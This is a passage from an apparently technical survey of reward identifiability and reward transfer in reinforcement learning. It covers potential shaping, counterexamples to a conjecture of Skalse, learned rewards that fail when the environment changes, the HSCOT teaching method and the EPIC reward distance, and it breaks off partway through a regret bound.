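Of the three changes that preserve the policy ordering in one environment, only S′-redistribution depends on the transition function. This suggests, but does not prove, that two rewards order policies the same way in every environment exactly when they differ only by shaping and scaling. The result for one environment allows a different combination of changes in each environment. Two rewards might differ by a factor of 2 and one redistribution in one environment, and by a factor of 0.5 and a different redistribution in another, so that no single factor and potential work in every environment.

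*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent can pull a lever in a room. Pulling it may take the agent to a red room, a blue room or anywhere else. Under R, a pull earns 1 if it leads to the red room and ε if it leads to the blue room, where ε is a positive number other than 1. Under R̂, the two amounts are swapped. All other transitions earn 0 under both reward functions.

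Let p be the probability that the lever leads to the red room, q the probability that it leads to the blue one, and x the expected discounted number of pulls under some policy. The expected returns are

J = x(p + εq)  and  Ĵ = x(εp + q)

Both brackets depend on the environment but not on the policy. If p and q are both zero, every policy earns nothing under either reward. Otherwise both brackets are positive, so both rewards rank policies by how often they pull the lever. With ε = 0.5, the value of one pull is as follows:

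| Chance of red | Chance of blue | Value under R | Value under R̂ | R̂ value ÷ R value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The last column gives the scaling factor between the two rewards in each environment, and it varies. No fixed combination of scaling and shaping turns R into R̂. Staying in a room without touching the lever earns zero under both rewards, so the shaping potential would have to be zero in every room. That leaves only scaling, and no factor c satisfies both 0.5 = c × 1 and 1 = c × 0.5.

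The example works only because nothing else has any value. Suppose a button next to the lever always earns 0.75, and the agent can use only one of them. If the lever always leads to the red room, the lever is optimal under R (1 against 0.75) and the button is optimal under R̂ (0.75 against 0.5), so the two rewards no longer have the same optimal policies in every environment.

A stricter test does distinguish the original pair, R and R̂. It requires two rewards to agree on every comparison between probability distributions over complete runs that start in the same state. The same paper proves that rewards meeting this requirement can differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. R and R̂ fail the test because a run into the red room is better than one into the blue room under R and worse under R̂. But an agent never chooses between these runs, because each environment fixes the lever's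 probabilities. A person comparing recorded runs could tell the two rewards apart, although optimal agents would behave the same under both. Canonicalisation, which maps rewards that differ in harmless ways to one standard representative, would also treat them as different if it removed only shaping and scale.

This loophole closes if rewards depend only on the state the agent enters. For any two lotteries over the other states, we can then build an environment where one action leads to the first lottery, another leads to the second, and the agent stays wherever it lands. The better action is the one with the higher expected reward. So if two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment, they must agree on every choice between lotteries. By a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this requires R̂ = cR + k, with c positive. Given at least two actions and four states, the same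 c and k apply to all states. Adding k is a form of potential shaping, so two rewards of this kind have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. The same condition determines whether they give the same full ordering of policies in every environment.

### Rewards made only of penalties

Two rewards can also have the same optimal policies in every environment without ranking all policies the same way. In 2025 Joar Skalse proposed an example in which all rewards are zero or negative. He argued that if R and R̂ are zero on exactly the same transitions, they have the same optimal policies under every transition function, even if their penalties differ in size.

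The claim is false as stated. Suppose a state has two actions that both end the task. R gives the first action a reward of −1 and the second a reward of −2, and R̂ swaps these values. Neither reward is ever positive, and both are zero on the same transitions, but the first action is optimal under R and the second is optimal under R̂.

The claim also requires every state to have an action that incurs no penalty, whatever state follows. An agent can then avoid all penalties in any environment, so the best possible return is 0. A policy is optimal exactly when it has no chance of ever incurring a penalty. Since R and R̂ penalise the same transitions, they have the same optimal policies, whatever the size of each penalty. If any state lacks such an action, and there are at least two actions, we can choose penalties in that state that give the two rewards different optimal policies in some environment.

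With the extra condition, such a reward works like a set of rules that the agent can always obey, with a fine for breaking each one. The sizes of the fines make no difference to an agent that never breaks a rule, but they affect how the reward ranks agents that do, so the two rewards can order policies differently.

### A conjecture and a counterexample

Skalse conjectured that two rewards have the same optimal policies for all transition functions exactly when they have the same policy ordering for all of them, except in cases like this, where their optimal policies do not depend on the transition function.

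The conjecture is false as it stands, because an agent may have real choices to make while some of its options carry penalties too large for them ever to be optimal. For example, suppose a building has a hall, a red room, a blue room and a storeroom, and an agent has three actions, a, b and c. Going from the hall into the red room earns 1. In the storeroom, a earns 0, b earns −100 and c earns −200, wherever the agent goes next. Everything else earns 0. The candidate R̂ is the same except that in the storeroom b earns −200 and c earns −100.

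With γ = 0.9, an agent can collect at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in positive rewards. This can't make up for a penalty of 100, since a has no penalty and the agent can avoid all later penalties too. An optimal agent under either reward therefore never takes b or c in the storeroom. The two rewards are equal everywhere else, so they have the same optimal policies in every environment.

The other parts of the conjecture's conditions fail. If an agent starts in the storeroom and every action sends it to the blue room permanently, taking b is better than taking c under R but worse under R̂, so the two rewards order policies differently. The optimal policies also depend on the transition function. In the hall, the agent should take a if a leads to the red room and b to the blue room, but it should take b if the destinations are swapped.

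The example relies on a fixed discount factor and on rewards that depend on the action. With a γ close enough to 1, the agent could make up for a penalty of 100 with later rewards. If the penalties were attached to states instead of actions, an environment could force the agent to choose between two of them, and the two rewards would then have different optimal policies. That is why the conjecture holds for rewards that depend only on the next state. Any corrected version of the conjecture for the general case would have to ignore how the two rewards rank behaviour that is never worth choosing.

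There may be no simple description of all pairs of rewards with the same optimal policies in every environment, so Skalse also asked how hard it is for a computer to check a given pair. He placed the problem in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is an environment in which the two rewards have different optimal policies. A computer can check this proof by finding the optimal policies for that environment, which takes a reasonable amount of time. The argument assumes that if such an environment exists, there is one whose probabilities don't take too many digits to write down. Skalse left open whether a fast method can decide every case or whether the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, and no published answer seems to exist.

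### One task, several environments

A designer may start from the behaviour they want, rather than from a given true reward, and look for a reward that produces it. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward can exist for each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

The paper's example has two environments with the same three states and two actions. From the start state, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, an agent that does this ends up staying in state 1, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 makes the desired policies optimal. In the second environment, the agent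 ends up staying in state 2, so the rewards must be swapped. No reward that depends only on the state can therefore make the desired policies optimal in both environments.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action and the next state. Their own example does not carry over, because a reward of 1 for each desired action would work in both environments. But a desired ranking of policies can create the same conflict. Suppose a hall has a left and a right door, one leading to a workshop and the other to an exit. The workshop has a left and a right button, and pressing either sends the agent to the exit. The designer wants this ranking:

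- For an agent that would press the left button, taking the left door is better than taking the right.
- For an agent that would press the right button, taking the right door is better than taking the left.

If the left door leads to the workshop, a visit must be worthwhile for agents that press the left button but not for those that press the right one, so the left button needs the higher reward. If the right door leads there, the right button needs the higher reward. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in both, even one of the form R(s, a, s′), because pressing a given button is the same transition in both environments.

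For many tasks, a designer does not need to know precisely which environment the agent will face, contrary to what Abel and colleagues conclude. The conflict arises here because the designer asks for the same actions in both environments even though their effects have changed. If the desired policies in each environment are the optimal ones for some true reward, that reward already expresses the task in all of them. A designer who can specify which outcomes matter can avoid the conflict by letting the right actions vary between environments.

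Given a finite list of environments, a computer can determine whether a single reward expresses the task in all of them. For a fixed environment and policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the reward values, so requiring an acceptable policy to beat an unacceptable one gives a linear inequality in those values. Abel and colleagues combine the inequalities from all the environments into one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, they keep the program small by comparing these policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single state. The program either returns a reward that works in every listed environment or shows that none exists.

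## Why a reward that works in one environment can fail in another

A reward can lead to good behaviour in one environment because it contains facts about that environment, such as which way the goal lies. In an environment where those facts are different, even an agent that optimises the reward perfectly may do the wrong thing. Such facts can get into a reward when a designer rewards particular moves instead of the result they should achieve, or when an algorithm learns the reward from people.

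### Rewarding the route instead of the result

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by Knox, gives a simple example in which an agent in a gridworld should reach a goal in as few steps as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives expresses this exactly, because the return is then minus the number of steps. Knox compares this with a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other action. Both rewards make the shortest route optimal, but the second penalizes only mistakes, so someone has to work out beforehand which actions are mistakes. Knox then asks what happens if the goal moves.

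An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares. It can move left or right, and it finishes when it reaches the goal at the right-hand end. The true reward is −1 per step until the agent finishes, while the candidate reward is 0 for moving right and −1 for moving left, both without discounting. With either reward, the agent walks two squares to the right and finishes.

If the goal is instead at the left-hand end, the agent walks two squares to the left under the true reward. Under the candidate reward, those two steps would give a total of −2, while moving right gives 0. The agent therefore walks to the right-hand end and pushes against the wall forever. It receives 0 at every step under the candidate reward. Under the true reward, it receives −1 at every step, and no policy does worse.

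The agent gets stuck only because pushing against the wall carries no penalty. If the candidate reward penalized each push by 1, every way of staying in the corridor forever would eventually add up to a penalty of more than 2, so the agent would go to the new goal. A fact about the old environment does the most damage when it lets the agent collect an undeserved reward repeatedly.

Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", but they often do the opposite. Of 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox reviewed, 13 added rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Knox examined eight of these in full, and none used a method known to preserve the optimal policies. Knox also reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error, changing it until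 the trained agent behaved well. Trial and error can fit the reward to the task and learning algorithm used in the trials.

### Learning an advantage or a value by mistake

Learning algorithms can produce a reward much like Knox's without anyone intending it. The value V(s) of a state is the best return attainable from it. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of the current state:

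A(s, a) = R + γ · (expected value of the next state) − V(s)

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others. In the corridor with the goal on the right, the first four squares have values −4, −3, −2 and −1. From the middle square, the advantage of moving right is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and the advantage of moving left is −1 − 3 + 2 = −2. This is Knox's candidate with a larger penalty.

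Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an algorithm can arrive at the advantage. Their method trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from an agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the classifier takes for the expert's. In the simplest version, the classifier contains a function f(s, a) that serves as the learned reward, and it estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

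exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π is the agent's policy. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can only guess, so this probability is one half everywhere. That makes f(s, a) the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. In their setting, where the expert's choices are partly random, this logarithm is the advantage. The learned reward is then only a record of what the expert tends to do in each state.

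The formula for the advantage looks like potential shaping with the value as the potential. But potential shaping, which is safe in every environment, uses the state the agent reaches, while a stored advantage uses the state that the action led to in the old environment. The table compares the two in the corridor after the goal has moved to the left. The potential is the old value, with 0 for the right-hand square, and the stored advantage gives 0 for pushing right in that square, continuing its old pattern.

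| Agent's move | Shaped reward | Stored advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Middle square to second square | −2 | −2 |
| Second square to the new goal | +2 | −2 |
| Total for reaching the new goal | 0 | −4 |
| Each push against the right-hand wall | −1 | 0 |

The agent stays at the wall under the stored advantage because it would never recover the reward it loses by moving to the new goal, whereas the shaped reward returns that loss as soon as the agent arrives.

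Using the value itself as a reward fails in the same way. The agent would get −1 for entering the fourth square and 0 for each step at the right-hand end, but −3 for entering the second square, so it would go right. The value is also less safe than the advantage, because it can cause bad behaviour even in the environment it came from.

### How a slight confusion of reward and value can cause the worst outcome

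*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this problem in an environment with three states. The agent can "move" or "stay", and its performance is the average true reward per step over an endless run.

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | no change |
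| Instrumental goal | −1 | terminal goal | no change |
| Terminal goal | M | common state | common state |

People want the terminal goal for its own sake and the instrumental goal only as a step towards it. The paper's illustration uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 in 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal.

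Over an endless run, the value of a state measures how much better it is to start there than elsewhere. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal's value is about 16.8 and the terminal goal's is about 18.9. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, but its value is high because the terminal goal is one step away.

Marklund and colleagues describe a candidate that confuses reward and value to degree β as

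candidate = (1 − β) · reward + β · value

apart from harmless scaling and added constants. With β = 0.13, the candidate gives about 1.31 for the instrumental goal and 19.9 for the terminal goal. A full round trip earns about 1.25 per step, less than the 1.31 for staying at the instrumental goal. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average is −1. With β = 0.12 it would still make the round trips and perform perfectly, so a tiny change in the candidate takes normalised regret from 0 to 1.

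The threshold lies near 13% for these numbers, but it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach again. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a confusion of about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the agent ends up with the worst average if M is large enough and ε small enough. They trace this to two properties of the environment:

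- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The candidate from the 13% example can be harmless in another environment. Suppose the terminal goal leads back to the instrumental goal instead of the common state. Under the candidate, alternating between the two goals then earns about 10.6 per step, compared with 1.31 for staying. The agent alternates, and its average true reward of 9.5 is the best possible. Testing the candidate only in this environment would therefore reveal no problem.

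Confusion of this kind can arise when an algorithm learns from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person may prefer a clip because it ends in a state that leads to more reward later, but a standard algorithm assumes that the person adds up only the rewards within the clip. If two clips start in the same state and last one step, the person in effect compares the values of the two final states, and the algorithm attributes the choice to their rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In their environment, with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst average whenever M exceeds about 1.08. The goal is worth pursuing only if M exceeds 1, so the method fails in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing. With longer clips, the learned reward is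 a mixture of reward and value.

The theorems about bad outcomes cover only this small environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect that learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value in practice. But they point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high there, and the agent could return to the ladder without limit, but completing the level ended the game.

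### What behaviour in one environment can establish

An engineer who has only watched an expert needs to know which rewards could explain the behaviour. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the number of steps on each type of ground. A reward is consistent with an optimal policy π if no other action in any state beats the one that π takes. For a vector of weights w, this means

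w · [μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0 for every state s and action b

where μ(s, b) is the discounted total of each feature when the agent takes b in state s and then follows π. Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The weights that satisfy all of them form the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour.

For example, suppose each paved square costs a walker 1 and each muddy square costs 4, with no discounting. An observer knows that only these two features matter, but not what they cost. Let p be the cost of a paved square and m the cost of a muddy one. The observer watches the walker choose in two places:

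| Environment | Available routes | Walker's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | one muddy square or five paved ones | mud | m ≤ 5p |
| Yard | one muddy square or three paved ones | pavement | m ≥ 3p |

Watching the walker in the park alone leaves half of all possible directions for the pair (p, m). Adding the yard leaves about 2% of them, because the penalty for mud must then be between three and five times the penalty for pavement. Watching the walker in the park for longer would not rule out any more directions, because the walker always makes the same choice there.

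One reward that fits the park gives +1 for mud and 0 for pavement. It makes the muddy route worth 1 more than the paved one, as does the true reward, under which the muddy route is worth −4 and the paved one −5. In the yard, an agent with this reward also walks through the mud, but there the true reward makes the muddy route worth 1 less than the paved one. Since the agent has taken the worse of only two routes, its normalised regret is 1.

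This example follows the proof of a theorem by Larian and colleagues. Suppose two environments have the same features and the same true reward, and the second allows a comparison between runs that no combination of comparisons in the first can reproduce. Then some reward fits all possible feedback in the first environment but not in the second. The proof constructs such a reward by changing the weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, far enough to reverse one in the second.

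A second environment doesn't always add information. Larian and colleagues examine a pair of small gridworlds in which every reward that fits the optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second don't fit in the first, so demonstrations in the first grid are enough for both. The researchers also sampled 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid and found that some narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge, while others left a wide range.

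The uncertainty is much greater if the reward can depend on every detail of a transition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right there moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three actions work in the same way. Here is a pair of rewards that no expert's behaviour in this grid can tell apart:

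| Agent's actual movement | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

In the slippery grid, trying to go right gives an expected reward of 1 under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left gives −1, and trying to go up or down gives 0. If the ground dries and every move goes in the intended direction, Reward 1 favours going right and Reward 2 favours going left.

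The paper proves that this problem arises both for experts who act optimally and for two standard models of experts who act partly at random. The rewards that fit such an expert's behaviour under one transition function always include some that disagree as much as possible under any other. This holds even with unlimited data and when the two transition functions differ only slightly and in a single state.

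The theorem concerns the worst case, and small changes in the environment may require extreme rewards. If the agent slipped diagonally only 1% of the time, Reward 2 would have to give 199 for a diagonal step to the right to keep the same expected value. A learner that prefers simple or moderate rewards would probably never choose it. The paper notes that a learner can do better if the true reward is likely to be simple and the learner looks for simple rewards, but this improvement comes from an assumption about the reward rather than from the expert's behaviour.

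A similar theorem covers changes in the discount factor, because potential shaping cancels only under the discount factor it was built for. For example, a shaping bonus of 90 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving one step later cancel out when γ is 0.9. If γ rises to 0.99, the same shaping reduces the return from the visit by 9, which may be enough to make the agent avoid the room.

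### Choosing environments in which to teach a reward

If one environment leaves too many possible rewards, a teacher can use several. Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing them, called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or HSCOT. The teacher knows the true reward and can give four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two runs, corrections of a run, and emergency stops. Each piece of feedback imposes one or more inequalities on the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

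1. List all the inequalities that feedback could impose in each training environment.
2. Choose the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet on the chosen list, and repeat until the chosen environments cover them all.
3. Choose pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.
4. Give the feedback to a learner, which infers a reward from it.

The researchers tested HSCOT in six-by-six gridworlds and in LavaMiniGrid, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. They generated 50 layouts in each domain, excluded 10 of them from the teaching, and repeated the experiment 10 times. For comparison, another teacher gave the same amount of feedback but chose it at random across the training layouts.

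In the gridworlds, rewards taught by HSCOT had zero regret in the held-out layouts with every kind of feedback, while random teaching left substantial regret. In LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT reduced regret to zero or nearly zero with demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Emergency stops worked less well, with an average regret of 0.188 over one set of 50 layouts. A stop only compares the rest of a run with standing still, so it gives no information about features that don't appear in that run.

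HSCOT also needed fewer layouts on average:

| Feedback | Gridworld, HSCOT | Gridworld, random | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random teaching used more environments but still produced worse rewards, so variety alone is not enough. The quality of the rewards depended on whether the feedback covered the inequalities that separate good rewards from bad ones.

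The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the teacher can give. With five pieces of feedback in a single small grid, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because each one shows that the expert's action is better than every alternative at each step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most, because they can also rank two bad runs against each other.

These experiments test the method under favourable conditions. The teacher makes no mistakes, the learner knows the right features, and the held-out layouts come from the same generator as the training ones. None of the experiments confines the teacher to one environment, so they do not measure how much the additional environments helped.

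### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues instead restricted the form of the learned reward so that it can encode less information about the environment. They call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of transition functions, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every transition function in the set. This matches the strong form of universal optimality, with the set as the environment class, but is slightly stricter because Fu and colleagues add a bonus for random choices to the return. Doubling a reward R makes the bonus relatively smaller and changes the optimal policy, so 2R is not disentangled with respect to R. They mention that the definition could allow some loss, as universal effectiveness does, but leave this for later work.

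One recommendation is to learn a reward that depends only on the current state. If the true reward depends only on the state, then all actions are equally good in an environment where they all have the same effect. A learned reward that gives more for one action than for another would produce the wrong policy there, so it cannot be disentangled for all transition functions.

Potential shaping makes a reward depend on the next state as well as the current one, yet it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far when they state a stronger theorem, that a reward disentangled for all transition functions must depend on the current state alone.

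Their other theorem gives conditions under which behaviour in one environment is enough to learn a disentangled reward. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must reproduce the expert's policy, and the environment must be "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all transition functions.

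The proof is short if every action has a certain outcome. Let the learned reward be r(s) + φ(s), where r is the true reward. If both rewards give the same optimal policy, there must be a function f of states for which

φ(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

for every state s′ that an action can reach from s. The left side does not depend on the action, so f must have the same value at all the states reachable from s in one step. These are the linked states. If chains of links connect all the states, f is the same everywhere, and so is φ.

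A ring of six squares shows what can go wrong without this condition. The agent must move one square clockwise or anticlockwise at every step, and the links connect odd squares only with odd squares and even squares only with even squares. A learned reward could include a bonus for odd squares, and nobody would notice, because the agent lands on one every second step whatever it does. In a new environment where the agent can stand still, it might stop on an odd square to collect the bonus forever.

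To learn such rewards, Fu and colleagues changed the function inside the classifier to

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h captures the potential shaping that the classifier needs to recognise the expert's moves, and g is the reward that engineers reuse in other environments. If the environment is deterministic and the theorem's other conditions hold, g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the value function up to a constant.

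One experiment tested a reward-learning method in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it in an environment with different transition probabilities performed optimally. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the method recovered an advantage function instead, and an agent trained on that function in the changed environment did only slightly better than one acting at random.

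In a harder test, the researchers learned a state-only reward from a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the learned reward crawled with the other two legs and scored 130.3, while an agent that imitated the original robot's movements scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred much better than the movements did but still fell well short of the true reward.

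*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many key results about the method hold only if outcomes are certain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state environment shows why. It is decomposable because either state can follow each state, but the agent's actions make no difference, so an expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that some decomposable environments do not yield disentangled rewards, and proposes a different condition:

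rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition means that a function of states must be constant if it always equals its expected value one step later. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same condition for discount factors close to 1. The derivation assumes that each state has a single optimal action, which excludes environments like the two-state one.

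Fu and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with the theorem about the slippery grid, because the rewards in that example depend on how the agent moved, which a state-only reward cannot express. A state-only form does not protect against every mistake. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the candidate that results from confusing reward with value depends only on the state, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the candidate fails to reproduce optimal behaviour even in its own environment.

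Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also causes problems when the true reward depends on actions, for example because a robot should save energy. A state-only reward cannot penalise a wasteful movement that leads to the same state as an efficient one. The restriction can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,839.8 when the learned reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could not.

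## EPIC: a distance that does not depend on the environment

Teaching a reward in several environments, or restricting its form, makes errors less likely but does not measure the errors that remain. When researchers have the true reward, as in a benchmark, they can compare it directly with a finished candidate. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) does this without training an agent or using a transition function. It puts both rewards into a standard form that removes potential shaping, then measures how strongly the two forms correlate.

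### Removing potential shaping

The first step is canonicalisation. Choose one probability distribution over states and another over actions, and draw a state S, an action A and a next state S′ from them independently. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E stands for the average over the random draws. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The formula then becomes

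C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

Suppose a designer adds shaping with a potential Φ whose average over the states is Φ̄. The four terms change as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
- γm(s′) changes by γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′);
- −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γΦ̄;
- −γm̄ changes by γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄.

These changes add up to zero because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential. So the canonical form stays the same, and we can compute it without knowing Φ.

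For example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms, with γ = 0.9. The true reward R gives 1 for going from room 1 to room 2 and 0 for any other transition, whatever the action. R′ is R shaped with a potential of 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2. All states and actions are equally likely in the random draws.

| Move | R | R′ | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
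| Room 1 to room 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| Room 2 to room 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

Under R, the average reward for leaving is 0.5 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, so m̄ is 0.25. The second row is then 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.275. Under R′, the averages are 5, −5.5 and −0.25, and the same row is 10 − 4.95 − 5 + 0.225, which is again 0.275.

In the last column, the rewards for the two moves out of each room average zero. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues use this property to describe the canonical form as the shaped and shifted version of R for which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero. It differs from R only by shaping, so it ranks all policies as R does in every environment.

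### From correlation to distance

The second step removes differences of scale. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between the two canonical forms, a number from −1 to 1 that does not change if we multiply either of them by a positive number or add a constant. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

If one canonical form is a positive multiple of the other, ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. If the two have no linear relationship, ρ is 0 and the distance is √½, or about 0.71. If one is a negative multiple of the other, ρ is −1 and the distance is 1. We can picture each canonical form as an arrow with one coordinate for each transition. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and the distance is the sine of half that angle, so distances of 0, 0.71 and 1 correspond to angles of 0, 90 and 180 degrees.

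With equal weight on all moves, some candidates for the two-room reward compare with R as follows:

| Candidate | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| R′ or 100R | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for going from room 2 to room 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 for every step that ends in room 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| −R | −1 | 1 |

The second candidate rewards a different move than R does, but an agent can only repeat either move by making the other in between, so the two rewards are nearly equivalent. The third candidate matches R on going to room 2 but favours staying there, whereas under R the agent should leave so that it can come back. The agreement in one room and the disagreement in the other almost cancel.

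EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the true reward is hard to query. If a benchmark's makers know that their substitute reward is within 0.05 of the true one, any candidate within 0.10 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true reward.

Correlating the returns of whole runs would be simpler, but shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each return, which distorts the correlation whenever runs start in different states. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can then bring the resulting distance close to 0 or 1 for the same underlying rewards. They also tried finding the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other, but this requires a slow numerical search, and the result can depend on which reward comes first.

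### The coverage distribution and estimation from samples

Computing a correlation requires choosing how much weight to give each transition. These weights form the coverage distribution, which may be uniform over all transitions or come from recorded behaviour, such as that of an agent acting at random.

According to Gleave and colleagues, rewards look more alike than they are when coverage is narrow and less alike when it is broad. In the grid with the goal and the fire, recordings of careful walkers contain almost no steps into the fire, so an error in the reward there barely affects the distance. A uniform distribution includes jumps between opposite corners, and differences in how two rewards score those jumps raise the distance even if no real environment allows them. If neither step of the calculation draws a state, its reward has no effect on the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend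 broad coverage of the transitions that could plausibly occur.

Breadth also matters for canonicalisation, because an error on one transition changes the averages used to compute the canonical values of other transitions. With 100 states and four actions, all equally likely, an error of 1 on a single transition changes the adjustment to any transition by at most about 0.0025. The change could be much larger if the draws were concentrated on a few states.

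In a large environment, researchers estimate the distance from samples:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of random actions and next states.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate m(s) and m(s′) by averaging the reward over the second batch, and add them to R(s, a, s′) as the formula prescribes. The last term, γm̄, is the same for every transition, so the correlation does not depend on it.
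4. Do this for both rewards and correlate the results.

With 32,768 samples per batch, this takes about a billion reward evaluations but only 65,536 samples from the environment. On the toy task for which training agents would have taken about four hours, 25 comparisons with 4,096 samples per batch took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide.

This practice departs from the theory because the next state in recorded data depends on the state and action, whereas canonicalisation draws all three independently. Skalse and colleagues point out that using different distributions in the two steps breaks some of EPIC's theorems. One reason is that the proofs rely on the canonical rewards averaging zero over the coverage distribution, which only independent draws guarantee.

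### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of an agent that optimises the candidate, even in an environment nobody has tested. Let π* be optimal for the true reward R, π̂ optimal for the candidate, and J the true expected return. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

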